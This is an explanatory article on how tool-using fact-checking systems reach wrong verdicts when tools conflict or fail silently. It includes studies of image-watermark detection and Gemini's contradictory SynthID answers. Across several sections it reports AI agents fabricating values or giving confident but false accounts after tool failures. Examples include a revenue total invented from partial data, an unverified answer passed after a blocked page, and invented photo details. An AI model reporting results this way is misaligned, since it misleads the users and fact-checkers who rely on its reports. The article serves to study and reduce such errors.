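# Conflicting evidence in tool-augmented verification: how disagreeing or failing tools produce wrong verdicts

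## What a tool-using verifier does and how its verdict can be wrong

Automated fact-checking uses software to check factual claims against evidence. In a tool-augmented verifier, a recent form of this software, a language model calls outside tools (web search, a database, a calculator, an image detector) and turns their results into a verdict. The tools supply facts that the model lacks, but they also fail, return wrong results and contradict one another, and the verifier still has to give a verdict.

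Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, divide fact-checking into three stages: choosing claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, and verifying the claim against that evidence. They note that this can take a professional hours or days. The classical program runs the last two stages once, in a fixed order. A search component passes its top documents to a classifier, which labels the claim.

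In newer systems, a language model directs the search. *MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the model tools for searching Wikipedia, Google, Google Scholar and archives of research papers. *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines web search with credibility ratings for 2,847 sources and a Python interpreter for checking numbers. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a picture alone. It examines regions of the image, runs reverse-image searches and opens source pages to check whether the depicted situation has factual support.

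### From claim to verdict

The stages are easy to follow with a made-up claim from *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) that the founder of Acme was born in France. Three passages together establish the claim: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France.

The verifier first splits the claim into sub-claims or questions that a tool can answer. Here the questions form a chain, because the verifier can't search for the founder's birthplace until an earlier search has produced the name Mira. Pavlíček and colleagues tested one search procedure that checks each intermediate answer against a quotation from its source before inserting it into the next query. Without such a check, a mistake about the founder makes every later query about the wrong person. Even with the check, the source may be wrong. MERMAID splits the claim with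 a separate model call, which outputs triplets of subject, relation and object. Cao and colleagues inspected 200 of these by hand and found errors in 1.5% of the subjects, 4% of the relations and 7.3% of the objects.

The verifier then chooses its tools. The program of Cui and colleagues drafts a plan that lists the claims to verify, the tool for each and the order of use, and it can revise the plan as results arrive. MERMAID picks one tool call at a time, based on the previous results, for at most five steps. If the model has not settled on an answer by then, the program forces a verdict from whatever evidence it has, with the same kind of label that a finished investigation would receive.

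The collected results usually exceed what the judge can take in. In the system of Pavlíček and colleagues, a search returns up to 40 candidate passages, but the judge sees only the evidence packet, which holds at most eight. Each passage is limited to 2,400 characters and the whole packet to 16,000. The program repeats the selection whenever new candidates arrive, so a new passage can replace an old one. If "Mira was born in Alder" is dropped, the judge lacks a link in the chain, even though the search found them all.

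The judge, usually another call to a language model, receives the claim and the packet. In this system, it returns a verdict on the claim, a stance and confidence for each passage, an estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covers, and a written justification. Fixed rules then check whether these parts are consistent. A verdict of supported or refuted stands only if the judge marked at least one passage with the same stance at a confidence of 0.6 or more. For a supported verdict, the judge must also report that the evidence covers the claim's assertions.

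Other designs assign the final decision differently. In *Fact or Fake?* (2026), which covers claims that pair text with an image, several model agents argue over the collected evidence, and a neutral judge then combines their arguments. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), models propose findings, each with a word-for-word quotation, and code decides the verdict. The code labels a claim refuted if admitted findings refute it and none supports it, supported in the reverse case, and conflicting if there are admitted findings on both sides. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a successful mechanical check confirms a claim only if the claim states exactly the fact that the check tested. Otherwise, the tool may have correctly answered a related but different question.

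### Labels and benchmarks

A verdict takes one of four labels. Two are decisive, *supported* and *refuted*. *Not enough information* means that the evidence doesn't settle the claim either way, and *conflicting evidence* means that it points both ways. Guo and colleagues prefer supported and refuted to true and false because many systems never assess the evidence. Most approaches assume that the source is trustworthy and measure whether the claim agrees with it, so a verifier can represent its sources correctly and still endorse a false claim. Some systems offer fewer labels. EviScene returns only supported or refuted, and Cao and colleagues tested MERMAID with two labels, which leaves no way to abstain.

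*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is one of two benchmarks that recur throughout this research. Its annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one entity for another. The resulting 185,445 claims are labelled supported, refuted or not enough information. When the label is supported or refuted, a system earns credit only if it also returns the right evidence sentences. The annotators worked to a strict standard of proof, under which "Shakira is Canadian" counts as not enough information even beside a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships.

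*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators broke each claim into an average of 2.6 questions and answered them using web pages that, as far as the search engine could tell, were published before the claim. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), the dataset also includes roughly 1,000 web articles per claim, so researchers can test a verifier without live search.

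AVeriTeC has all four labels, but its fourth, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers both sources that disagree and technically true claims that mislead by leaving out context. This label is also rare, applying to 6.3% of the 1,000 test claims. Of the rest, 62.0% are refuted, 25.5% are supported and 6.2% lack enough evidence, so a program that labelled every claim refuted would be right 62% of the time. Some of the reference labels are also open to dispute. When a second group of annotators relabelled 100 claims, its agreement with the first was 0.619 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

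Verifiers do badly on the two rare labels. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system scored above 0.1 on either label in the second AVeriTeC shared task, an open competition. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports scores close to zero on both for claims with images. A low AVeriTeC score can come from weak search as well as weak judgement, because AVeriTeC's original scoring method gives no credit for a correct label when the retrieved evidence falls short of the reference.

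### Four errors in the verdict

The two most obvious errors are labelling a false claim supported and labelling a true claim refuted. Overall accuracy can hide which of these a system makes. Wang and colleagues tested systems on 377 accurate pictures and 1,150 inaccurate ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, running as their agent, labelled only 29.71% of the accurate pictures supported but 95.13% of the inaccurate ones refuted. A much smaller Qwen model that they trained for the task labelled 80.11% of the accurate pictures and 78.00% of the inaccurate ones correctly. Because most of the pictures are inaccurate, both systems score about 79% overall, even though Gemini rejects most of the accurate ones.

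A third error is a decisive verdict without grounds, which can occur even when the label is correct. GPT-5.5, judging the same images without tools, reached a balanced accuracy of 75.87% (the average of its success rates on accurate and inaccurate pictures), but its explanations met the benchmark's strict standard for sufficient evidence in only 3.67% of cases. With the agent's tools, its balanced accuracy rose only to 78.13%, while the evidence figure rose to 50.49%. Similarly, FEVER's first baseline system got 50.91% of labels right, but only 31.87% when correct evidence was also required.

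A program can label claims correctly without evidence, partly because of the test data. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on four datasets. On ClimateCheck, a collection of climate claims from social media, the most accurate model received only the claim, without evidence, and scored 61.8%. The wording of those claims evidently reveals part of the answer, and a verifier that relies on such patterns can fail when the wording changes.

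The fourth error is abstaining despite sufficient evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues ran one version of their test with small evidence stores in which almost any search succeeds. With their simplest search procedure, 34 claims were labeled "not enough information" although the reference label was decisive. In 33 of those cases, the packet contained all the reference evidence, but either the judge abstained or a validation rule overturned its verdict. This result comes from one 9-billion-parameter model under easy search conditions. Search still matters, since accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across the models Usmanova and colleagues tested when they replaced retrieved evidence with the reference evidence. Abstaining is the correct response to the packet after a failed search, so only tracing the evidence from store to verdict can show whether an abstention was correct or ignored sufficient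 evidence.

### Four kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi et al., 2024) sorts the contradictions a language model encounters into three groups: those between supplied text and the model's memory, those between supplied texts, and those within the model's memory, where rewording a question changes the answer. This scheme treats everything from outside the model as a single context. For a verifier, it also matters whether two contradictory passages came from the same tool, because each tool has its own ways of failing, and whether the passages address the same part of the claim.

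**Documents from one tool can conflict.** *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a social media post claiming that a new study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. A search may return both a widely shared headline that presents the study as vindication for opponents of vaccination and statements from the journal and from epidemiologists that the study shows no such causal link. *CoVer* defines this kind of conflict as any case where the documents for one sub-claim include both a supporting and a refuting one.

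Documents can conflict in this way without any of them being false. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) lists misinformation as one of six types of conflict, along with inference, time, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. For example, two population figures for the same city can both be right if they are for different years. The seven models in that study also favoured whichever evidence came earlier, so the order of evidence in the packet may affect the verdict.

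When different tools disagree, their results may not even have the same form. The image-forensics system in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (2026) runs seven detectors. All return a score for how likely the image is to be fake, and three also return a heatmap of suspicious regions. A separate auditing model examines each detector's output and can mark it invalid, which removes that detector from every later stage. This can remove a conflict between detectors before the final judgement, and the verdict then depends on whether the auditor excluded the detector that was wrong.

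**Conflicts between a tool and the model's memory.** In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026) asked seven models the same benchmark questions twice, once told to use only memory and once told to use only tools. GPT-4o's two answers differed on 14.1% of the questions, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant's differed on 83.2%. When GPT-4o's answers differed, the tool-based one was right about half the time and the remembered one about a fifth of the time, and both were wrong about 30% of the time. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the remembered answer was right more often than the tool-based one (on 11.6% of all questions against 8.3%).

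Those results are evidence against a fixed rule of always believing one side. However, the models are now old, and the questions were mostly exam and mathematics problems. The conflict rate was lower on fact verification. A wrong tool-based answer also doesn't always mean the tool is faulty, since a model can pass the wrong arguments to a working calculator.

**Between sub-claims.** The vaccine post also contains this kind of conflict, since evidence may support the part that says excess mortality rose and refute the part that blames vaccination. Zhang and colleagues stress that the two sub-claims need not contradict each other, but their separate verdicts pull the overall verdict in opposite directions. This can happen even when every tool works perfectly. Further searching will not resolve it, because the overall verdict depends on what the post means, and specifically on whether it asserts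 the causal link or only the trend.

### The error rates of one tool

When tools disagree, the weight of each result depends on how often the tool returns "supports" for false claims and "refutes" for true ones. If tool A returns "supports" for 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and "refutes" for the rest, it is wrong on 10% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A single accuracy figure would not show these two error rates separately.

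The likelihood ratio combines them into a measure of what one particular result is worth. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define it for medicine as the probability of a test result in people with a disease divided by its probability in people without it. For a verifier, true claims take the place of the first group and false claims that of the second:

likelihood ratio of "supports" = 90% / 20% = 4.5

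By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the claim is true after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false at the start, odds of 1 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%. A result of "refutes" has a ratio of 10% / 80% = 0.125, which would lower a starting probability of 50% to about 11%. Neither result of tool A meets the medical rule of thumb, cited by Deeks and Altman, that strong evidence in most circumstances means a ratio above 10 or below 0.1.

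The starting odds matter a good deal. Among the decisive labels in AVeriTeC's test set, the ratio of supported to refuted claims is 25.5 to 62.0, which gives odds of about 0.41. The same "supports" from the same tool raises those odds to 1.85, a probability of only 65%. A tool with a third result, such as "nothing found", needs a third ratio, and counting that result as "refutes" would lose information.

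In a hypothetical case, a verifier checks one claim with three tools. Tool B has the same error rates as tool A, and tool C is more accurate than both.

| Tool | Returns "supports" if the claim is true | Returns "supports" if the claim is false | Result for this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | supports |
| B | 90% | 20% | supports |
| C | 95% | 5% | refutes |

Two of the three results support the claim, but the one against it comes from the tool with the lowest error rates. A majority vote and a rule of trusting the best tool would therefore give opposite verdicts. The table also doesn't show whether A and B reached their results independently or from the same web page. If they used the same page, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate confirmations.

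## Tool failures with and without an error message

A likelihood ratio shows how much to trust a tool that has checked the claim. Sometimes a tool fails to check it because the search times out, a login page blocks the article or the database returns results for a different query. A failure is loud if the tool returns an explicit error, and silent if it returns a normal-looking result that is wrong, out of date or incomplete. Models usually react to loud failures but often miss silent ones.

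### How a call fails

Many failures start with bad input from the model. If a formula is missing a bracket, a calculator returns an error and the model can correct the formula, but other tools accept faulty requests. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database of people for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The term "vp" returned 28,417 people and "vice_president" returned none, both with HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success. When they wrote the size range as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the size filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as without it.

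Whether such a request produces an error message depends largely on the tool's published specification. Across 27 vendors, faulty values led to an explicit error in all 111 cases where the specification stated the rule in machine-readable form. Where the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 cases failed silently. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose gateway they used for these calls. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports silent failures in 11 of 15 public research APIs. Some ignored a misnamed filter and returned counts up to 691 times too large.

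A timeout normally comes with an error, and a retry may succeed. But an error can mislead. One vendor in the study by Li and colleagues returned the error code for a bad request when requests came too often, which would lead a program to rewrite a valid query. According to *MiroFlow* (2026), agents (language models that call tools over several steps) frequently mistake technical faults for missing data and then make up an answer.

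**Denied access** may produce an error code, a cookie notice or a placeholder instead of the text. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a model judged 2.74% of 6,852 citations unverifiable, and in at least 23.9% of those cases it had been refused access to a page. The label therefore partly reflected publishers' access policies.

A blocked page can also lead a judge to approve a wrong answer. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with web tools had to check an agent's answer about directors' favourite films, but a bot filter blocked the page with Ari Aster's list. After about 20 failed searches, the judge passed the answer with a confidence of 0.72, reasoning that the films it couldn't verify were well known. An archived copy of the page shows that one of them, *Fanny and Alexander*, is not on the list.

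An **empty result** can mean that nothing matches the query or that the tool couldn't interpret it. The search for "vice_president" returns the same empty result as a search for a job that nobody holds.

Some tools return **partial data** without indicating that anything is missing. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, give the example of an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent reports as "the records". When Dip and colleagues asked 14 APIs for more records per page than they allow, 6 returned a shorter page without an error. A verifier could wrongly support a claim that something never happened because the record of it was on a later page.

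**Stale data** was once correct but is now out of date. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, reports that agents sometimes make the opposite error, using current figures when the question specifies an earlier cutoff. A verifier that checks an old claim against today's figures makes the same mistake.

The result may also describe the **wrong entity**. Singh and colleagues found that the search function of ChIP-Atlas, a biology database, returns similar matches instead of exact ones and doesn't distinguish a molecule from its chemically modified form. Sometimes the model substitutes the entity. Li and colleagues asked models to find certified pre-owned cars with a tool whose description listed only "used or new". The models chose "used" in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars.

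Finally, a tool can receive the right request and return a wrong value in a normal format, such as 21 for (2 + 3) × 5.

### Why an error message helps

A model can act on an error message without having the right answer. To detect that a well-formed value is wrong, it has to compare the value with something else, such as its own estimate, an earlier result or another tool's output. Verifiers often call a tool because the model lacks the fact, so in those cases it has no good estimate of its own.

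Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested the effect of the error signal. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional account, and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the result couldn't support or gave a false reason for declining. No answers were dishonest when the result was marked "status: error", but 45.3% were when it was marked "status: ok" and the value had been replaced by "[REDACTED]".

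The information often goes missing before it reaches the model. Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 scientific tools. They traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent. They had picked tools whose documentation suggested problems, so these numbers don't show how common silent failures are in general.

### The broken calculator

Research on silent errors in language models' tools largely goes back to *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024). Most earlier work on recovering from tool errors had assumed that correct input gives correct output and that errors produce error messages. Sun and colleagues distinguished errors caused by the tool's input, by missing context, and by the tool itself. They then tested the last kind with a calculator that gave wrong answers.

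Five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, received 300 arithmetic problems, each with a calculator result that had one wrong digit, the wrong magnitude or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than their best accuracy without a tool.

A short warning that the tool can make mistakes helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but Gemini 1.5's only from 93% to 95%. Models did even better when they only had to accept or reject a result. GPT-4 was right at least 91% of the time with every prompt, but some smaller models began to reject many correct results once warned.

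Models were also more likely to catch an error in a problem they could solve themselves. This is less encouraging for fact-checking. In a more realistic test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the output of a household robot's object detector and action planner. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed errors and false alarms, were at most 69 out of 100. Sun and colleagues suggested that conflicting results from several tools could help expose hidden errors.

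### Noticing a failure and recovering from it

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) studied what happens when a tool fails partway through a longer task. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, travel bookings, stock trading and similar services. The 1,920 trials covered six models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the reasoning and instruct versions of Qwen3.

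Each trial had either no fault or one fault. Three of the four fault types produced an error: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing. Another model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The agent counted as having recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

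| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Agent recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |

The three faults that produce an error message require different responses, yet agents noticed them at almost the same rate. They noticed the fault without an error message about 32 percentage points less often. The last row gives the no-fault baseline for both columns. Agents reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, and when a model did the same task twice without any fault, the two end states matched in just 63.3% of cases. Recovery was clearly below that figure only when a tool had disappeared.

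Agents frequently missed wrong values but still often recovered from them. Recovery here concerns the state of the environment, such as which files exist or which bookings were made. Kraishan points out that a wrong value that an agent only reads changes its report but not the environment. A verifier's only output is its report, so the detection rate is more relevant than the recovery rate.

Agents that noticed a fault did not always recover from it. For the same type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but this link weakened and was no longer statistically significant after Kraishan also controlled for differences between models.

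Reasoning models noticed faults less often than instruct models from the same family, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Both recovered about equally often. The comparison covers only three pairs of models, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. Part of the gap in noticing could also come from the measurement, because an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it was counted as having missed it.

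Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. This had no significant effect. For wrong values, detection went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The warning in *Tools Fail* worked better, perhaps because those models judged a single result and weren't in the middle of a plan.

More detailed instructions can help. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) warned agents about possible failures and listed ways to recover. On tasks with a one-time silent failure, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. Even with these instructions, recovery averaged 37 points lower for silent failures than for loud ones. The silent failures they tested include implausible outputs, such as a negative stock count, which are easier to spot than plausible wrong ones.

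### Confident answers from partial data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded final answers, which bear more directly on a verdict. Their 30 tasks required agents to combine information from files, databases and a local web server, and each task had an alternative route to the answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with nine types of fault, in 2,100 faulted runs. They counted an answer as fabricated if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

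The share of correct answers ranged from 18.9% for the smaller Llama to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4, and the share of fabricated answers from 25.9% down to 5.5%. Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9%) but fabricated answers more than three times as often (19.0%), so a model's success rate is a poor guide to how it fails.

The type of fault mattered more than the model. Partial data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, the highest rate of any fault. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, only 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure.

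These faults also differ in where they occur and whether a retry helps, so Kaynar and colleagues ran another test in which only the returned content varied. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a denial. Partial data gives the model something to build an answer on. Agents did little to check partial or malformed data, repeating the call at most once in 91% of those runs.

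Kaynar and colleagues then added a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the agents. After an error appeared, it reviewed each step and could send the agent corrections. Before the final answer was accepted, code checked whether its main values appeared in the tool results and recalculated sums and averages. The second model then checked only whether the agent had answered the right question. An earlier version, which just asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

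With this monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, but for partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the second model never intervened because no error had appeared. The code could detect little either, because a sum over half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received. Validation rules that check only whether a passage supports the verdict have the same limitation.

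Telling agents never to make up values reduced overall fabrication to 13.7%, but it also failed with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. The agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing. Written reasoning did help, as overall fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% without it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kraishan's result, because Kraishan compared separately trained models, while Kaynar and colleagues switched reasoning off in the same agents.

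Catching partial data requires querying the tool again, as Dip and colleagues did for database counts. If 120 samples meet condition A, the number that meet both A and B plus the number that meet A but not B must equal 120. If it doesn't, the tool has probably ignored or misread a condition. Without this check, seven open models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of faulted runs. A warning based on the check left 70.1% wrong, because the models mostly reported the suspicious number anyway. When the program withheld the number, 1.7% were wrong, but correct answers also fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Three more recent models, all versions of GPT-5.6, gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulted runs without the check.

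### How far this applies to claim checking

None of these experiments measured verdicts on ordinary factual claims. The researchers also caused the failures on purpose, so the percentages show what happens after a failure, not how often verifiers encounter one.

Some differences favour verifiers. A web search usually returns several passages, so one truncated page may not matter, and many verifiers can answer "not enough information". That option could prevent many wrong verdicts. When Dip and colleagues explicitly allowed models to answer that the count couldn't be determined, wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. A verifier with only two labels, or one that must give a verdict after a fixed number of steps, lacks this advantage.

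The database searches of Li and colleagues may be the closest match to claim checking. In 94 runs, the agent ended up with an empty result because the service hadn't recognised its search term. In 41% of these runs, the agent told the user that no such records existed, which amounts to refuting a claim that they exist. In another 12%, it invented a figure. Only 11 agents tried another term, and none found the records.

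### What a tool should report

A tool can prevent many of these mistakes by describing its result as well as returning it. Suppose a verifier checks whether the made-up French city of Alder had 80,000 inhabitants in 2015.

| Field | Example | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Query understood, one match found | Reading a timeout or an ignored filter as "no such record" |
| Completeness | 1 of 1 records returned | Treating the first page as the whole list |
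| Time | 2015 census, retrieved today | Comparing the claim with the current population |
| Item checked | City of Alder, France, without suburbs | Using the figure for another Alder or for the wider region |

The evidence is strongest for the status field. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

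A status field should also distinguish kinds of failure. The verifier in *LongSearchEval* (2026) records an access failure only if every cited page was unreachable because of a timeout, blocking or a similar problem. A page that loads but doesn't support the claim counts as a different outcome, because an unreachable page provides no evidence about the claim.

Dip and colleagues recommend that APIs indicate when they have cut a page short. They also want APIs to reject unknown parameters, so that some failures that are now silent would return an error message. Listing the accepted values in the tool's specification has a similar effect. When Li and colleagues did this for one parameter that the models had got wrong in all 88 attempts, the errors disappeared.

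These fields can't reveal every silent failure. If the census table itself contains a typing error, the tool will correctly report a complete result from 2015 for the right city, and only a second source can expose the mistake.

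## Image detectors that contradict themselves or find nothing

Silent failures also affect tools that check whether AI made an image. In 2026, one newsroom ran Google's SynthID detector through the Gemini chatbot and got three incompatible answers about the same picture. Another found that Gemini repeated one file's result for the next file. Even when such a detector works, finding nothing is weak evidence that an image is real, because the detector recognizes images from only some of the programs that can make fakes.

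### What SynthID tests for

SynthID looks for a watermark, a pattern of small pixel changes that people can't see. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's two main components, an encoder that adds the pattern after a generator has produced the image and a decoder that later estimates whether the pattern is there. The system can compare the decoder's score with scores from sample images with and without the watermark, and abstain if the result is unclear.

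The decoder checks for the watermark, not whether an image looks fake. Fakes from a generator that doesn't add the watermark should therefore get the same result as ordinary photos. Gowal and colleagues stress that tracing an image to its source is a different task from detecting AI-generated content in general.

A watermark is harder to lose than metadata, the information stored alongside the image in its file. Many companies use a metadata standard called C2PA to record where an image came from, but OpenAI notes that uploads, screenshots and format changes can remove or break this record. OpenAI therefore added the SynthID watermark to its images.

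Detection can be very accurate when the watermark is present. Gowal and colleagues tested 10,000 photos with 30 kinds of alteration, such as rotation, compression and added text. The decoder found 99.98% of the watermarked images across alterations of random strength, using a threshold that flagged an average of 0.1% of unwatermarked images under the harshest alterations. These are Google's own results for a version it offers to partners, so they may not apply to the service inside Gemini.

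Gemini also puts a language model between the detector and the user. Kohli and Richardson (2025) write in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that the chatbot checks for the watermark and uses "its own reasoning" to write a response. Even if the detector is accurate, Gemini may fail to call it, attach the result to the wrong file or add details the detector can't supply.

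*Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) gives an example of Gemini inventing details. Novak uploaded an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly answered that AI had generated or edited the picture, but added that the original photograph, without the mascot, dated from March 2024. Novak found no such photograph. A SynthID result doesn't show whether AI made a whole image or edited part of it, so it gave Gemini no basis for describing an original.

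### Three answers about one picture

On 22 January 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Minnesota activist, looking composed during her arrest. About half an hour later, the White House posted a version on X in which Levy Armstrong was crying. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes what happened when it asked Gemini to check the White House's version for a SynthID watermark.

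The reporters uploaded the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's photo. Gemini answered that Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two files, and that Noem's version appeared to be the original. Based on this answer, The Intercept reported that the White House had posted an image doctored with Google's AI.

A few hours later, Google told the reporters that it couldn't reproduce the result and asked whether they could. This time, Gemini called the White House picture "an authentic photograph". The answer didn't mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. It also described Levy Armstrong as "stoic", which fits Noem's photo but not the White House one.

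Less than an hour later, they tried a third time. Gemini now cited SynthID and answered that Google AI had not made the image, though it couldn't rule out other AI products. The Intercept's original story, *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), has carried a note about the inconsistent results since 24 January.

Gemini's second answer was wrong, because evidence independent of SynthID showed that someone had altered the picture. Noem's version had appeared first, and a lawyer for Levy Armstrong who witnessed the arrest said that she hadn't cried. When asked about the alteration, the White House pointed to a spokesperson's post that said "The memes will continue." The Associated Press (2026) also called the picture manipulated and reported that Levy Armstrong had released her own video of the arrest.

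None of this evidence settles whether Google's AI made the alteration. In the first test, the detector may have found a watermark that wasn't there, or in the third it may have missed a real one. Gemini's answers may also have differed from the detector's actual results. The reporters hadn't saved the exact wording of their first question and had no easy way to run the detector without Gemini. They gave Google the files and information about their queries so it could check its logs, but the company didn't explain the discrepancy.

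A verifier should treat whether the picture was altered and whether Google's AI was used to alter it as separate claims. The evidence supports the first, but there is not enough information to decide the second. Nothing in the first answer suggested a problem, and the contradiction appeared only because Google asked the reporters to repeat the test.

### A result for the wrong file

In July 2026, the fact-checking site Lead Stories got contradictory answers from Gemini about a video and looked for the cause. In *Warning*, Schenk describes a test with an AI-generated image of a robot, a short AI video based on it, and a real photo and video of a person. Schenk uploaded two files in turn in each of four separate chats, and asked after each upload whether the file had a SynthID watermark.

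| First file | Second file | Gemini's answer about the second file |
|---|---|---|
| Real photo | AI image | No watermark (wrong) |
| AI image | Real photo | Watermark (wrong) |
| AI video | Real video | Watermark (wrong) |
| Real video | AI video | No watermark (wrong) |

In every chat, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second file. It reported the watermark in the AI image when that image came first and missed it when the image came second, so the miss can't be explained by a detector that was unable to find the watermark in that image. In a fifth chat, Gemini found no watermark in an AI video after checking a real image, which showed that the two files didn't have to be of the same type.

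Each time, the chat window briefly showed a notice that Gemini was connecting to a detection tool, so users had good reason to think it had checked the new file. Schenk suspected the mix-up happened between the call to the detector and the answer. The test can't show whether Gemini sent the old file again or received the right result and didn't use it. On 16 July, Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

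Detector errors and mixed-up files need different remedies. A more accurate detector, or a second one that uses another method, can reduce detector errors. But neither helps if the program attaches a correct result to the wrong file, and the error rates measured by Gowal and colleagues don't include such mix-ups. To catch them, the tool could return a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, along with the result. The verifier could then compare it with the hash of the file it meant to check. Until the fix, Schenk advised users to start a new chat for every file, which avoided the problem.

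This fault may not explain the contradictory answers in January. The Intercept's first test included several files in one chat, but Gemini gave different answers for the White House picture and Noem's photo, so it wasn't repeating one result. The word "stoic" in the second answer suggests that Gemini may have confused the two pictures, but that answer cited no SynthID result, so there is no sign that Gemini attached one to the wrong file.

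### How much a hit or a miss is worth

Even a correct result for the right file can lead to a wrong verdict if the verifier gives "no watermark" as much weight as "watermark found". Suppose that 19% of fakes trigger a detector, because most fakes come from generators that don't use its watermark, and that 0.1% of real photos trigger it by mistake. The likelihood ratios, here in favour of "fake", are:

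hit: 19% / 0.1% = 190

no hit: 81% / 99.9% = 0.81

If the image was equally likely to be fake or real before the check, a hit raises the probability of a fake to 190 / 191, or about 99.5%. The absence of a hit lowers it only to 0.81 / 1.81, or about 45%. This detector can therefore provide strong evidence that an image is fake but almost none that it is real. A verifier that calls images authentic whenever the detector finds no watermark would be wrong about 45% of those images.

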